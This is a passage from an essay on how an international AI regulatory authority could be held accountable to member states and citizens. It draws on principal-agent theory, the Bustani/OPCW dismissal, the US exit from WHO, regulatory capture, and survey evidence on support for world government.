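Member states choose an authority's director, set its budget and decide which countries remain members. A court can lift an unlawful order, but it doesn't have these powers. Member states can use them to correct an authority that has gone wrong, but one strong member can also use them to make the authority serve its own purposes.

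### Why states delegate, and what control costs

Critics of international organisations make complaints that can't all be true of the same body. Some think member states have lost control of the staff, some think the staff obey powerful Western countries too readily, and others think outsiders have taken over the organisations. In *Delegation under anarchy* (2006), Hawkins, Lake and colleagues examine these complaints using principal-agent theory, which economists developed to study relationships such as that between employer and employee.

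The member states of an international organisation (the principal) give its staff (the agent) limited authority to act on their behalf, and can take that authority back. States delegate when they expect the benefits, such as having someone else settle disputes or punish violations, to exceed the losses. They are less likely to delegate when they want different things, or when the voting rules don't reflect how powerful they are. Both conditions would make an AI authority hard to create. The United States and China disagree about its purpose, and with one vote per country, their share of the votes would be far smaller than their share of power. They might therefore insist on unusually strong control over the staff.

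Hawkins and colleagues call unwanted independent action by an agent "slack". An inspector who skips a tiring site visit is shirking. If she thinks all frontier training is too dangerous, and so reads the rules more strictly than members intended, that is slippage. Members can limit both, but every method has a cost:

- Detailed instructions leave staff less room to drift, but nobody can write a good rule for a training method that doesn't exist yet.
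- Screening candidates keeps out people whom members distrust. It also favours candidates who have never offended anyone.
- Reports and audits reveal drift, but members need their own experts to understand them, and more people get to see companies' secrets.
- Dismissals and budget cuts punish drift, but they also disrupt work that members want done.

Members therefore lose something by delegating even when the staff are completely loyal. Tight supervision can also defeat the purpose of delegating. The UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to visit, but Hawkins and colleagues think constant pressure from the United States and other Security Council members left them little real independence.

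More control may not make an agent more obedient. Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024), in *More control–less agency slack?*, point out that controls limit what an agent can do but do not explain how hard a particular agent will try to get round them. Staff can also gain influence before an organisation exists. According to *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012), officials of existing organisations regularly help states design new ones, and sometimes win wide discretion even when they openly oppose what the states want.

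### Power from expertise and routine

Principal-agent theory has to assume what the staff want. Barnett and Finnemore's *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) argues that this approach misses much of a bureaucracy's power, which comes from its expertise and from people's respect for impersonal rules. Officials decide what counts as "development" or who counts as a "refugee", and governments then act on those categories. The staff of an AI authority would have similar power if they defined "dangerous capability", even if they followed every instruction.

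The same routines can make a bureaucracy fail. Barnett and Finnemore argue that officials can become so attached to their rules that they neglect the purpose behind them. Suppose an authority's staff have spent ten years enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ operations on training runs, and their forms, software and careers all depend on it. If better algorithms then let developers train dangerous models below the limit, the staff might go on conscientiously enforcing it and miss those models.

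This account is harder to test than principal-agent theory, because it explains what makes such behaviour possible or likely without predicting when it will happen. But it identifies a problem that rewards and punishments can't solve. If members replace a disloyal director, her successor may follow the same bad procedure. They would do better to have outsiders review the authority's definitions every few years, including some who don't expect to work there.

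### Agents and trustees

An inspector who ignores a government's wishes may be doing what members hired her to do. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish an agent, who should do what the principal wants, from a trustee, whom the principal chooses for her judgement. A trustee can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within her powers and served the purpose of her office. A judge, for example, is a trustee whose job includes refusing to bend the law for the people who appointed her.

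An AI authority would need both officials who follow members' instructions and officials who act independently. The official who buys its computers should follow instructions. But if the American government asked the chief inspector to overlook a violation at an American laboratory, she would abuse her position by obeying. Members therefore have to judge an inspector by whether she followed the evidence, not by whether they like her findings. That is harder to judge, and a government that dislikes a finding can easily claim that she ignored the evidence.

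### Seven ways to hold power to account

Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, an earlier paper by Keohane, included elections as an eighth, which he and Grant dropped as irrelevant to present global institutions. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how well each mechanism would work on an authority that could use force.

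| Mechanism | Who uses it | What the target can lose | Strength against an authority with force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Senior officials | Career prospects | Strong over staff, but doesn't reach the director |
| Supervisory | Member states | Freedom to act; the director's job | Strong if members are well informed and can agree |
| Fiscal | Funders | Money | Strong only while the authority needs their money |
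| Legal | Courts | Legal powers; sometimes an official's liberty | Strong if someone will enforce the ruling |
| Market | Investors and customers | Cheap capital, sales | Weak, unless the authority borrows or sells AI |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Their cooperation | Weak |
| Public reputation | Other organisations and the public | Prestige and support | Weak on its own |

All seven checks work after the fact, although fear of them may prevent some abuses. If an authority wrongly destroys a data centre, members can cut its budget the next year, but that won't restore the data centre. A body with coercive power therefore also needs checks that apply before it acts, such as requiring a second signature on the order.

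Grant and Keohane conclude that organisations such as the World Bank are more accountable than their critics suppose, but mainly to powerful states. They write that senior World Bank officials who severely antagonise the American government have to resign, and give the former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz as an example. Their view that multilateral organisations are more accountable than companies and campaign groups is open to dispute, because they also cite a 2003 One World Trust study that scored 18 bodies and found no significant difference between the three types.

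Grant and Keohane's conclusion also applies to organisations that depend on their members. They found that the United States was largely immune to outside sanctions when it invaded Iraq in 2003, because it had its own money and army and strong support at home. An authority with its own army and income would be more like a great power than like the World Bank. Supervision, budgets and courts would restrain it only if members kept control of something it couldn't do without, such as its ammunition or electricity.

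### Appointment: the removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, in 1997. In May 2000 its members reappointed him by acclamation for a second term, ending in May 2005. The International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes, described what happened next in *Judgment No. 2232* (2003).

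In February 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the OPCW's budget, asked Bustani to resign. It accused him of poor financial management, secrecy and destroying staff morale. In March it asked the Executive Council to pass a motion of no confidence in him. Seventeen members supported the motion, five opposed it and 18 abstained, leaving it well short of the required two-thirds of all Council members. The United States then called a special session of all the OPCW's member states. On 22 April, 48 of the 98 states taking part voted to dismiss Bustani at once, seven voted against and 43 abstained.

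Bustani said the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. He has also argued that it wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there a year before the invasion. The United States said it wanted him out because of his management.

Bustani took the OPCW to the tribunal. The organisation argued that his dismissal was a political decision, which the judges had no power to review. The judges disagreed, ruling that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative act even when the motives are political. They reasoned that fixed terms protect the independence of an organisation's head, and that letting members dismiss the head at will would expose the office to political pressure. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify removal, but only after the accused had defended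 himself before an independent body. The members had given Bustani no such hearing, and their decision mentioned only a "lack of confidence".

In July 2003 the tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of his term, plus €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW already had a new head. The judges did not rule on whether American pressure had made the vote an abuse of power. The OPCW had to pay the damages from a budget funded by all its members, so the United States, which had led the campaign against him, bore only part of the cost.

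Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling should go. *The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* welcomes it as support for the autonomy of international organisations. The commentary *Casenote* observes that the head of an organisation is more than an employee. Governments have to work with a director-general, and if most of them have lost confidence in her, a contract won't restore it. But under the judgment, members can still remove someone who has failed badly, as long as they make specific charges and let someone independent hear the answer. The 48 governments could have done this in 2002.

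### Budget and exit: the United States and the World Health Organization

President Trump gave notice on 20 January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO, which he accused of mishandling the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States had provided about 18% of WHO's money, and the latest two-year budget was $6.8 billion, according to Daily Maverick's *WHO chief to cut costs, reset priorities after US exit, document shows* (2025). The US share came to roughly $600 million a year. The withdrawal took a year to become official, but three days after the notice, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told staff that the organisation would stop hiring and cut travel.

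The United States formally left WHO on 22 January 2026. By then, WHO had halved its management team and expected to lose about a quarter of its staff by mid-year, according to Prothom Alo's *US withdraws from the World Health Organization*. *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026) reports that WHO cut its core budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34.

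The effects on health are harder to measure. According to Pulse Kenya's *Sh36 billion debt row at heart of US-WHO divorce* (2026), the United States stopped taking part in the global network that tracks influenza viruses, and the polio eradication campaign was $440 million short and cut its 2026 operating budget by 30%. Other donors had also reduced their aid, so the American exit probably explains only part of the polio shortfall. In September 2026 Tedros denied that WHO was in crisis and said no new round of cuts was coming, according to RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026).

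The rules on leaving did little to protect WHO. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw if it gave a year's notice and paid its dues for that financial year in full. It gave the notice but left without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million. The State Department denied that American law required payment before departure. Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law, told Reuters that leaving without paying was a clear violation, but that Trump was "highly likely to get away with it".

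China is now the largest payer of WHO membership dues, though its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 it promised WHO an extra $500 million over five years. Each year's share would be about a sixth of what the United States had been paying annually. Seventeen months later, 林 reports, nobody could trace a payment, and China had put forward one of its own health officials to succeed Tedros. The United States also has a plan to stop funding a regional body, the Pan American Health Organization, according to Samantaroy's *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (2026).

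### How concentration turns accountability into capture

An American official could reasonably call both cases accountability, since members had complaints about Bustani's management and WHO's handling of the pandemic and used the powers they had. A critic could just as reasonably say that a powerful country was punishing organisations that displeased it. The same powers allow both, so the important question is how many governments have to agree before anyone can use them.

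Suppose an authority has 100 members, and each decides independently whether to stop paying. If the authority has behaved well, each member still has a 10% chance of stopping for its own reasons. If it has abused its power, the chance rises to 50%. The table compares the authority's chance of losing at least 18% of its budget when one member pays 18% and when every member pays 1%. For simplicity, the first row ignores the other members' decisions.

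| Who pays | Chance of an 18% cut after good conduct | Chance after an abuse |
|---|---|---|
| One member pays 18% | 10% | 50% |
| Each member pays 1% | 1% | Almost 100% |

When many governments share the cost of an authority, it is less likely to be punished unfairly and more likely to be punished when it deserves it. This advantage shrinks if governments copy each other, and 林 reports that several countries reduced their funding of WHO after the United States did. Formal votes have the same weakness. If governments voted to dismiss Bustani because they feared losing American money, the 48 votes against him reflected far fewer than 48 independent judgements.

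Leaving an authority also reduces a government's leverage over it. A threat to withhold money can win a concession and be repeated the next year, but a government that leaves gives up its vote, and officials have less reason to listen to it unless they hope it will return.

### Remedies and their price

The authority's founders could make it harder for a single state to use these means of control, but each such change would also make it harder for voters to correct the authority by electing a new government.

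| Remedy | What it prevents | What a newly elected government loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Threats to dismiss the director at any moment | The chance to replace a predecessor's choice quickly |
| Dismissal only for cause | Removal over an unwelcome finding | A way to remove someone who is honest but wrong |
| Assessed dues, which a formula sets for each member | Donors paying only for projects they like | The right to stop funding work its voters reject |
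| Independent income | Attempts to starve the authority | The power of the purse |
| Delayed exit | Sudden departure | The ability to keep a promise to leave at once |

Bustani's term was renewable, as the director's would be in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. A director who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever can block it. A single term of six or seven years would remove that reason, but members who chose a bad director would have to wait longer to replace them.

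Tedros wants dues to cover half of WHO's budget eventually, so that it is "no longer a contractor to the biggest donors", according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026). Dues give an organisation more freedom over its spending, but a large member can still refuse to pay, as the unpaid $260 million shows. If each member's share were capped at 10%, a refusal would cost about half as much as the American one did, but smaller members would have to pay more from the start.

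An independent income would protect an authority from members that don't pay, but it would create a worse problem by weakening members' control over it. Grant and Keohane note that control over money was fundamental to the rise of Parliament's power in seventeenth-century England. A king with enough income of his own could govern without Parliament, much as Frederick William governed Brandenburg without the Estates. The obvious source of income for an AI authority would be a levy on chips. A 0.1% levy on $500 billion of annual sales would raise $500 million a year, but the authority would then earn less whenever it restricted the industry.

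A required notice period has prevented a withdrawal at least once. Trump first gave notice that the United States would leave WHO in July 2020, and President Biden cancelled it in January 2021, before it took effect. The year's notice gave American voters time to elect a president who reversed the decision. In 2025 the notice period offered less protection, because US funding stopped long before US membership ended.

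The democratic objection to these remedies is serious. Americans elected Trump again after he had already tried to leave WHO, so they had good reason to expect another attempt, and rules that prevented the United States from leaving would have overridden their choice. But people in countries that depend on WHO's vaccination programmes had no vote in that election, so its result is a poor measure of whether WHO deserved punishment.

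Founders could respond by making it hard for one government to correct the authority alone but possible for many to do so together. They might let three-quarters of the members dismiss a director after a hearing, without having to prove misconduct, and write that power into the director's contract. They could also guarantee income only for the authority's judges and independent evaluators, and have members vote each year on the enforcement budget. A government could then punish overzealous inspectors without cutting off funds for the judges and evaluators who are supposed to restrain them.

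### An authority that needs two states and a few companies

An AI authority would depend on the United States far more than WHO does. If members paid dues in proportion to their computing capacity, the United States would owe about three-quarters of the budget, more than four times its share at WHO. A cap on dues would limit the financial loss if the United States left, but the authority would still lose access to most of the data centres it was supposed to inspect.

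An authority with two dominant members instead of one could still be captured. The two could agree to leave each other's laboratories alone. If they disagreed, ambitious officials could play them off against each other, or each government could build its own faction among the staff. Smaller members would have some protection if they controlled something both powers needed, such as the chipmaking machines made in the Netherlands and Japan.

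Companies would influence an authority differently from states. *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* (Erman and Furendal) distinguishes companies' market authority, which comes from economic power, from their epistemic authority, which comes from being trusted to judge evidence about AI. Both can lead to regulatory capture, in which companies steer the body that regulates them. OpenAI, for example, lobbied European lawmakers while they were negotiating the AI Act. Companies could also press national governments to instruct the authority, or lobby the authority's staff directly.

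A company could capture the authority without bribing anyone. Suppose the authority has too few experts, so a leading company lends it engineers, gives it free computing time and opens its models for study. The engineers write the first safety tests, which concentrate on dangers their employer already knows how to handle. The company's models pass and a smaller competitor's fail. Everyone has acted honestly, but the authority's staff now share the company's idea of what "safe" means. Barnett and Finnemore's account explains why dismissing the director would change little.

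Erman and Furendal accept that companies can support values such as transparency, if their commitments are more than public relations. But nobody has authorised companies to decide on the public's behalf, so including them doesn't make an authority more democratic. States could instead give formal tasks to civil-society groups, as they did when the Geneva Conventions gave the International Committee of the Red Cross a role in monitoring the laws of war. But these groups would have trouble checking frontier models, because few can afford the chips or the researchers.

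The authority could reduce its dependence by buying its own computers, paying its own engineers and having several rival teams write each test. Host governments could also legally require companies to give it access to their models. These measures would protect the authority against any one company, but much less against the American government. Even if it split its contracts among five American suppliers, it could lose all five to a single order from Washington.

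## Accountability to citizens

American voters could punish a president who used such an order to cripple the authority, but people in Kenya or Indonesia could not, even if the authority was protecting them too. Firm control by member states can therefore leave most of the world's people without a say. They might gain one through their own governments, new bodies that represent them directly, or a right to complain. Political theorists disagree about whether any of these would make a world authority democratic.

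### Whether an international organisation can be democratic

Robert Dahl, who had warned in 1994 that larger political units leave each citizen with less influence, took a harder line in a 1999 essay, "Can International Organizations Be Democratic?" His answer was no, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, the people control what the government does.
2. Even in long-established democracies, citizens have little control over foreign policy. It is remote from their lives and hard to follow, so a small elite usually decides it.
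3. International organisations are more remote still, so citizens will control them even less.

Dahl thought popular control of international organisations would require elected offices, parties that competed for them across borders, and a public debate that ordinary people could follow. The losers of an election would also have to feel enough in common with the winners to accept defeat. He agreed that international organisations can be worth having without popular control, but he wanted governments to count the loss of democracy as a disadvantage when deciding whether to create them, and to stop calling them democratic.

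Voters have sometimes controlled foreign policy more firmly than the second step implies. Norwegians rejected membership of the European Community in 1972 and of the European Union in 1994, both times against their government's advice. But each time they were deciding a single yes-or-no question. An AI authority would make hundreds of technical decisions, such as how to count the operations in a training run, and few voters would follow them. Dahl's argument is therefore more convincing about an authority's daily work than about the decision to join it.

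The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik thinks critics like Dahl set the standard too high, because existing democracies would fail it too. Democracies leave interest rates to central banks and constitutional disputes to judges. In a 2002 defence of the European Union, Moravcsik argued that the EU mostly does this kind of work. It spends about 1% of its members' income, has no army, and usually needs a large majority of its member governments to agree. Voters can dismiss those governments, and Moravcsik thinks this indirect control is enough when an institution's mandate is narrow.

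An AI authority that only wrote testing standards would meet Moravcsik's conditions easily. One that could close a data centre by force would be more like a police force than a central bank, and voters usually expect politicians to answer for the police. Indirect control would also fail wherever people can't vote their government out.

Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix replied to Moravcsik in 2006 that citizens also need a contest over policy. People often work out what they want by listening to rival politicians argue, and they need an opposition that can take over if they change their minds. European elections offer little of this, because parties fight them mainly over national politics. If voters seem not to care about European policy, it may be because nobody has offered them a choice.

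The same could happen with AI. Suppose one candidate to lead an authority wanted to ban all training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and another wanted to allow larger runs under inspection. A public contest between them would show people the possible drawbacks of each policy. World politics has so far had only a weak version of such a contest. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how four candidates for UN Secretary-General made their case in live-broadcast dialogues that began in April 2026. Anyone could watch, but governments make the choice, and each permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate.

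David Held and Daniele Archibugi reached the opposite conclusion to Dahl. In the 1990s they argued for "cosmopolitan democracy", in which people have a democratic say at every level where decisions affect them, including the global level. Held reasoned that people lose control over their lives when they can no longer influence important decisions through national elections. He wanted each issue decided at the lowest level that could deal with it, so a world parliament would not run schools.

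Their case is particularly strong for AI, because a model trained in California can harm someone in Nairobi who has no vote in the United States. But it is a reason to want democratic control, and doesn't show how to meet Dahl's conditions. A defender can answer that institutions sometimes come first, and parties and a shared public debate develop around them. That happened to some extent in Europe, though Follesdal and Hix complain that after several decades it still hadn't happened enough.

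The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. A decision has input legitimacy when people accept it because they had a say in it, and output legitimacy when they accept it because it solves their problems. In this dispute, Moravcsik relies more on output legitimacy, and Follesdal and Hix rely more on input legitimacy.

An AI authority would struggle to earn acceptance through results alone. Health officials can count the children a vaccination programme has protected, but nobody can count the catastrophes an AI authority has prevented. If it halted 20 training runs and no disaster followed, supporters would say the halts had worked, and critics would say the runs had been harmless. Citizens would see the drawbacks of the halts much more clearly than the benefits, so they would have more reason to ask who had made the decisions and whether anyone had consulted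 the public.

### What parliaments, assemblies and complaints can compel

National parliaments have the strongest existing powers. In most democracies, a government needs their consent to join an important treaty, so they can keep a country out of an authority. Even a small parliament can sometimes delay a large agreement. In 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, held up a trade agreement between Canada and the European Union until it won assurances.

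Parliaments have less power once a country has joined an international body. Denmark's parliament keeps more control than most. Before important EU negotiations, a minister has to present the government's position to a parliamentary committee, and can't proceed if a majority objects. This binds only the Danish minister, so other governments can still outvote her. If 100 parliaments gave their delegates strict instructions, the delegates would have little room to compromise. For urgent halts, a parliament could let its delegate vote first and require her to explain the vote within a week.

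National parliaments can also act together. If enough of them object that a proposed EU law deals with a matter that should be left to the member states, the European Commission must reconsider the proposal, though it can keep it unchanged. Enough parliaments objected three times between 2012 and 2016. The Commission withdrew one proposal and kept the other two.

#### A world assembly

Since 2007, campaigners have proposed a parliamentary assembly for the UN. The General Assembly could create one as an advisory body without amending the UN Charter. National parliaments would send some of their own members at first, and direct elections might come later. The assembly could question officials and publish its opinions, but it couldn't force anyone to act.

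The European Parliament began in a similar way in 1952, when national parliaments chose its members from their own ranks. Unlike the proposed UN assembly, it could dismiss the executive from the start, by a two-thirds vote. Direct elections followed in 1979. In 1999 the whole European Commission resigned over mismanagement because the Parliament was otherwise likely to dismiss it. The founders of an AI authority could likewise give an assembly the right to dismiss the director long before any world election. But members from one-party states would probably vote as their governments told them to.

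#### Citizens chosen by lottery

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, chosen at random, to hear evidence and make recommendations. In 2021 organisers used a lottery to choose 100 people from around the world for a Global Assembly on climate change. It presented its conclusions at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, but governments had no obligation to follow them.

Ireland gave its citizens' assembly more influence by holding a referendum on its recommendation. The assembly recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on most abortions, and two-thirds of voters agreed in 2018. The world as a whole has no such referendum, but an AI treaty could require the authority's board to vote publicly on an assembly's recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them.

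Members chosen by lottery would be well suited to questions of value, such as how much risk to accept for a promising medical model. Lobbyists would find it hard to win them over in advance, because nobody would know who would be chosen. The experts who briefed them would be easier to influence, since many people who understand frontier AI are employed by the companies that build it.

#### Access and complaints

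Civil-society groups can often speak at international meetings and submit proposals. The Center for AI and Digital Policy sent the UN's advisory body a five-point plan that included an international panel to monitor AI's effects on society. Hickok and colleagues, who work at the Center, say the plan informed the body's recommendations, and the UN later created its Scientific Panel. If so, access gave a small group real influence. But the group had no right to an answer, and outsiders can't easily tell how much difference the plan made. Governments also control which groups get access. At the UN, a committee of 19 states reviews groups that apply for consultative status, and an organisation that campaigns against caste discrimination waited about 15 years for approval.

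Rights to petition and complain give citizens some influence over an institution. If a million EU citizens from at least seven countries sign a petition for a new law, the European Commission must reply in public, though it doesn't have to propose the law. Individuals can also complain about bad administration to the European Ombudsman, who can investigate and make recommendations but can't enforce them. An AI authority would need similar procedures for the general public, and stronger rights to a hearing for people directly subject to its orders.

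Complaints matter most to people whom national democracy leaves out. Oweke writes in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that companies and governments increasingly use AI across borders without answering to the people it affects. European authorities, for example, use AI in asylum cases to assess credibility and detect lies, and a mistake could send someone back to persecution. An asylum seeker in Greece can't vote in Greek elections, so even perfect democratic control of the Greek government would give her no say. She would have a say if she had the right to complain to an independent body that could make the government reconsider her case.

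### Counting states or counting people

An assembly or board also has to decide how to share out its votes. Hungary has about 10 million people and India about 1,380 million. If each country has one vote, a Hungarian's share of the vote is 138 times an Indian's.

The table divides 1,000 votes among the 17 countries that Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli surveyed for their research on world government. These countries, which include Hungary and India, together have about 4.2 billion people.

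| How the votes are shared | Hungary | India | Votes per million Hungarians | Votes per million Indians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally between states | 59 | 59 | 5.9 | 0.04 |
| By population | 2 | 328 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Half equally, half by population | 31 | 193 | 3.1 | 0.14 |

Under the mixture, each Hungarian still has about 22 times as large a share of the vote as each Indian, but India has more than three times the influence it would have if every state had an equal vote.

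If each state has the same number of votes, the nine smallest countries can outvote the other eight with only 9% of the people. If votes follow population, India and China can pass anything together, because they have 67% of the people. A double majority would prevent both outcomes by requiring approval from more than half of the states, representing more than half of the people. India and China would need seven other countries, and the nine smallest would need India or China. The European Union uses a stricter version of this rule for many of its laws. A double majority protects more people from being outvoted, but it makes it harder to stop a dangerous training run.

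Giving countries votes in proportion to their population treats people more equally only if people control how their government votes. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classed four of the 17 countries as not free: China, Egypt, Russia and Türkiye. Their governments would hold 24% of the votes if each country had one vote and 42% if votes were proportional to population. Direct elections to a world assembly would avoid giving these votes to governments, but China's government would first have to allow a free election. Excluding members who were not freely elected would leave more than 1.7 billion people in these four countries without representation.

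### How much support a world authority has

*Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) tested whether the public would reject a world government, as its opponents often assume. The study surveyed 42,469 people between 2017 and 2021. Each person read a randomly assigned description of one kind of world government, then rated their support for it on a six-point scale with no neutral option. Some read only the words "world government". Others read that it would be democratic, with free and fair elections or other ways for citizens to take part, or that it would deal only with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace.

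| Version of world government | Support, counting countries equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Limited to issues like COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and limited to issues like COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

Calling the world government democratic raised support by 19 percentage points, with each country weighted equally. Limiting it to global issues raised support almost as much. Doing both added very little, perhaps because either one was enough to reassure people who feared a world dictatorship. The democratic version limited to issues like COVID-19 had the highest support, but Ghassim and Pauli tested the two pandemic versions in only ten countries, none of them the United States, China or India.

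Some of this support is mild. With each country weighted equally, 28% of respondents only "somewhat" supported the version that was both democratic and limited to global issues, while 41% chose one of the two stronger answers. The respondents belonged to online survey panels, so they may not represent the population in countries where many people have no internet access.

In the United States, no version won a majority, and 31% of respondents gave no answer, compared with 1% or less in most other countries. An American refusal would be a serious obstacle, since the authority would need access to American data centres.

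Support tended to be higher in less free countries. The version that was both democratic and limited to global issues had 74% support in countries that Freedom House rated partly free or not free, and 64% in free ones. People who can't vote out their own government may see a world election as a chance to gain some power, though the survey can't establish their motives. With only 17 countries, the effect of freedom is also hard to separate from those of wealth, population and power.

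#### Whether people object to majority votes

A government might still fear a backlash if it let other countries outvote it. *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority* (Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi, 2017) tested for such a backlash in an experiment with 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. Respondents read about a "Global Climate Conference" of 190 countries that set limits on carbon emissions. The experiment randomly varied whether the conference decided by consensus or by majority vote, and whether its decisions took effect automatically or only after the national legislature approved them.

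Respondents then said whether the conference served an important role in society and should continue to make decisions. Their answers did not differ significantly between the versions, even though they had noticed that automatic decisions gave their country less control. People who took more interest in international politics saw the stronger conference as more legitimate.

The experiment could have missed a moderate backlash. For the first question, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the weakest and strongest conference was −13 to +5 percentage points in the United States and −3 to +15 in Germany. Reading about an imaginary conference is also very different from losing a job because a real authority has closed a data centre. Still, Anderson and colleagues found that people who thought the conference worked well and followed good procedures also tended to find it more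 legitimate. This is only a correlation, but it fits both of Scharpf's standards.

#### Surveys about AI

Neither experiment mentioned AI. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found that about three-quarters expected international laws on AI. Such laws could do anything from requiring common labels for AI-generated pictures to creating a power to halt training, so the finding is weak evidence of how strong an authority people would accept.

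Americans may want strict limits on AI without wanting a world body to impose them. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, 64% said superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. This is compatible with the American majorities against every version of world government that Ghassim and Pauli described. A more useful survey would ask people to choose between a national ban, a treaty between governments and an international authority.

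### Support is not authorisation

*Citizens Worldwide (Including Australia) Support a Democratic World Government*, Ghassim and Pauli's summary for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes their results as "strong popular mandates" for more democratic global governance. The results are good evidence that reformers have an audience, but they fall short of a mandate, because voters who give one know what they are authorising and can withdraw it later. Each respondent reacted to a single brief description, without learning who would command the army or how a country could leave.

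An authority can also have the right to rule without being popular. A chief inspector may be right to halt a model that millions of people use every day. Her authority to do so depends on whether the people affected, or governments that answer to them, gave her that power and can take it back, and on whether she respects the limits they set.

Erman and Furendal apply a similar test to technology companies. They distinguish "democratic agents", whom people have authorised to decide on their behalf, from "agents of democracy", who strengthen values such as openness but have no right to decide for others. Authorisation can be direct, as when Europeans elect the European Parliament, or indirect, as when elected governments appoint the European Commission. A company has neither kind, so at best it can be an agent of democracy, for example by publishing safety tests that parliaments can discuss.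 A developer that surveyed a million users and followed their wishes exactly might make better decisions, but the users could not overrule it if it stopped following them.

Erman and Furendal argue that it matters who authorises a decision, even a good one, because judging AI governance only by its outcomes overlooks who chose the goals. For example, a company that asks the public how to make a powerful model safe has already chosen the goal of building one.

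In 2023, accountability to citizens was still getting little attention in research on global AI governance. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) used a Council of Europe list to count 166 AI initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities. Most studies asked whether such rules would reduce risks or bring benefits. The paper called for more work on who had a say in writing the rules, and on how that related to the way officials then used their power. Since then the UN has created its Scientific Panel and its Global Dialogue on AI, which widen the discussion but give citizens no vote in either.

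### Countries outside the leading AI powers

Many countries have had little part in writing the existing rules. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) uses "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have faced economic marginalisation. Five Latin American countries helped negotiate the first binding AI treaty, which was drawn up by the Council of Europe, but by July 2025 none of the treaty's 16 signatories was from the Global Majority.

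Okolo and Raji argue that Global Majority countries should help start international agreements instead of signing finished ones. They propose rotating leadership, regional working groups with the power to make decisions, a fair share of seats for these countries on oversight bodies, and funding for travel and research. A rotating chair would change little on a board where the United States and China could veto everything, while a regional group would have much more influence if it could order an inspection or appoint a judge.

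Fuller representation might also change what the authority does. The African Union's AI strategy covers environmental dangers, such as data centres that threaten water supplies, as well as the loss of African knowledge and cultural identity. An authority designed in Washington and Beijing might test only for cyberattacks and loss of control, and African members could reasonably ask why it ignored harms their citizens already face. But each added task would widen the authority's mandate, and Moravcsik's case for indirect control depends on a narrow one. Members could instead leave the broader concerns to a separate body without enforcement powers.

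More seats for governments would not necessarily give their citizens more control. In April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a common declaration on AI, but some of those governments don't allow free elections. Consulting people directly would also be difficult. Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, so an online consultation would miss most of them. Organisers would have to talk to people in person, in their own languages, and pay them for their time.

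Members could also fund a shared team of evaluators for governments without an AI laboratory. A Kenyan delegate could then get independent advice before voting on a halt, instead of relying on American or Chinese experts.
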